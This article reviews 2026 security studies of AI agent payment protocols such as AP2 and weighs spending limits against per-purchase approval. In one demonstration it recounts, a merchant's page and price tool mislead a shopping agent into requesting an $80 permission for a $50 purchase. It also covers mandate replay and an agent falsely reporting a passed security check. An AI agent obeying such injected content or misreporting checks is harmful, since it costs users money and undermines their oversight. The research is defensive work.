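In *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined four protocols: AP2, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (from OpenAI and Stripe), and two for paying for online services (x402 and the Machine Payments Protocol). They translated each protocol's rules into a model for Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to break a security protocol. In these models, an attacker can intercept and resend messages, and the agent may do things the user didn't intend.

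For each rule, Tamarin either proved that it always held or produced a sequence of events that broke it. The researchers then added the smallest fix they could find and tested the rule again. Across 86 cases, they reproduced 46 known problems and found 40 new ones, including 10 in AP2 and 5 in the Agentic Commerce Protocol.

In the Machine Payments Protocol, a bad connection can make the server count the same spending twice, even though each step follows the rules. This happens when the server records a payment but its reply gets lost, so the agent repeats the request. In the household example, the $40 detergent order would use up $80 of the budget, and the dot would later refuse purchases the user could afford. Giving each order its own ID and counting that ID only once fixes the problem.

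The researchers also found that if a merchant's ID was blank, AP2's sample code compared only the name and website, so a different merchant with the same details could pass as an approved one. The 40 findings are gaps in specifications and sample code, and the researchers don't present them as proven weaknesses in live payment services.

#### A $50 limit that became $80

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to mislead the agent before anyone signs anything. They listed 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight high in at least one type of system. They then demonstrated attacks covering all eight on a system they had built, because no complete public system existed.

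In one demonstration, a user asks a shopping agent to buy one camera for no more than $50. A second agent is supposed to object if the shopping agent writes a payment permission broader than the request, but a software update has loosened its instructions. The merchant claims on its product page that a $50 purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and its price tool returns a range of $50 to $80 without naming who will receive the money. The shopping agent then writes a permission that lets any merchant charge up to $80. The user sees the explanation about headroom, gets no warning and approves. The merchant later charges $80 for the camera, and every signature is valid.

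This is the most worrying result for OpenAI's plan because it doesn't depend on a flaw in the signatures. A user who approves limits in advance can make the same mistakes as one who approves an order, but a mistake in the limits may affect every purchase made under them. The researchers recommend that the trusted screen show the exact maximum, flag any missing restriction, and reject any maximum higher than the user requested.

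The high ratings are expert judgments about severity and don't measure how often attacks would succeed. They seem consistent. When eight other experts scored a sample of the threats, 111 of their 120 ratings led to the same severity level.

#### Using a permission twice, or in the wrong shop

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when someone reuses a valid mandate. In a replay attack, the attacker submits the same mandate again. In a context-binding failure, a mandate meant for one shop or task works for another.

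The researchers, who work at eBay, simulated both. A basic checker that verified only the signature and expiry date stopped none of the attacks. Their own checker stopped all of them by accepting each mandate only once and comparing this value with the one in the mandate:

context = SHA-256(task ID, agent ID, merchant ID, scope)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, so changing the merchant changes the hash. Payments needed both protections because the single-use rule alone still let a mandate work at the wrong merchant, and the context check still let it be used again at the right one. Together they added only about 1.2 milliseconds per payment, even at 10,000 payments a second.

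The basic checker had no way to detect either attack, so the contrast between 0 and 100 percent is less dramatic than it looks. The study also predates version 0.2 of AP2, which addresses some of these problems. The researchers acknowledge that their checker can't help when a manipulated agent obtains a valid mandate for the wrong purchase.

#### Which findings matter for the Wallet

| Finding | Would it matter for a card-based wallet with advance limits? |
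|---|---|
| The agent requests a broader permission than the user wanted | Yes, whatever protocol the wallet uses |
| A repeated request counts twice | Yes, for the running total |
| A different merchant passes as an approved one | Yes, especially since card payments may show a parent company's ID |
| Someone reuses a permission | Yes, because a one-time card code protects only a single payment, and the agent could request a new one |
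| The agent falsely reports that the user passed a security check | Only if the network or issuer relies on reports the agent can alter |
| A lookalike address makes the agent fall back to an older version of AP2 | No, unless the wallet uses AP2 |
| A service delivers before a cryptocurrency payment is secure | No, because the issuer authorizes a card payment before the shop ships |

The cryptocurrency finding comes from x402, and its main lesson for card users is that a delivery and its payment need a reliable link.

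### Is it worth giving up the approval?

The best argument for advance limits is that the user doesn't have to be available. AP2 gives the examples of buying shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets, for up to $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. If the agent had to ask for approval at 3 a.m., the user might miss the tickets. Advance limits would also mean fewer requests, so people might consider the rest more carefully. Users can also set a monthly budget once, carefully, when they aren't rushed.

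Saving time on routine orders is a weaker argument for skipping approvals. To use invented numbers, if an approval takes 10 seconds and returning a wrong item takes 30 minutes, approvals save time overall when they catch more than one mistake per 180 orders. An agent that orders the same detergent every month may make fewer mistakes than that, but one that chooses gifts probably won't.

The case against advance limits is that only the user knows what they wanted. Software can check that a lamp costs $70 and comes from an approved shop, but not whether the user already has one like it. If a malicious page misleads the agent, any purchase within the limits will go through, and the user may not notice until the parcel arrives. The charge may also be harder to dispute, since the bank can point out that the user agreed to the limits.

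The benefits and risks also tend to grow together. Letting a dot buy immediately is more useful for concert tickets than for paper towels, where there is little harm in waiting until morning to approve the purchase. But tickets are expensive and often nonrefundable, and the request in AP2's example, for seats "close to the main stage", is hard to turn into a rule. Paper towels are easy to describe, and a wrong purchase costs little.

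Letting an agent buy within preset limits is reasonable for cheap, returnable products that the user has bought before, from shops the user has named. A monthly cap that the card network enforces would keep the worst loss small even if the agent were completely fooled. Other purchases should still need approval, and Visa's June description allows for both.

OpenAI could also introduce spending limits before it removes any approval steps. A $150 monthly cap would already be useful to Wallet users, because it would block a $900 order they had approved without reading.
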